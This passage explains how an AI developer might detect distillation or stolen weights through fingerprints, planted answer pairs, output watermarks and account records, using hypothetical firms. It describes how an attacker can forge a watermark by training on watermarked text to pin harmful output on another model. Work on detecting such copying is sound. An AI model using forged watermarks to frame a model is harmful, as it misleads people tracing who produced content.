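Fingerprints are poor at detecting this kind of copying. A model trained on Dot's answers doesn't contain Dot's weights, and it won't learn to call a washing machine "Admiral" unless its developer happened to ask Dot what to call one. A test with planted pairs would therefore normally miss the copying, even if the developer had copied millions of other answers.

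Natural fingerprints and marks spread over many answers might carry over to a distilled model, because it learns from the same kind of text. That would help Marlow detect distillation but make a match harder to interpret. If Spinwell's assistant ended its advice in Dot's secret pattern, it could be running stolen weights or a separate model trained on Dot's answers. A match on several planted pairs would indicate stolen weights.

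Output watermarks can also pass from one model to another. Gu and colleagues generated 640,000 watermarked passages with a Llama model and trained a second copy of the model on them. The second copy learned the stronger watermarks well enough for a detector to recognise its text. The campaigns that Anthropic described collected about 25 times as many answers. If those answers had carried a strong watermark, models trained on them might have shown traces of it, unless later training on other text had removed them.

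But an attacker can use the same method to forge a watermark, by training a model on watermarked text and then having it write something harmful. Gu and colleagues demonstrated this with a chat model. They recommend using watermarks only to detect text written by AI, not to blame a specific model for it.

The developer's own records are usually better evidence. Marlow could look for groups of accounts that share payment details or network addresses, ask similar questions and stay just below its usage limits. The US agencies also recommend that developers share such signs with each other, since a campaign may spread its requests over several companies. High use alone isn't good evidence, because an honest business customer can send just as many questions.

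In April, the White House promised to share information about distillation attacks with companies and help them coordinate, a response that Lawfare called underwhelming. Marlow can close fraudulent accounts and revoke their keys without waiting for the government. This stops the copier from collecting more answers through those accounts, but the copier can still train on the answers already collected.
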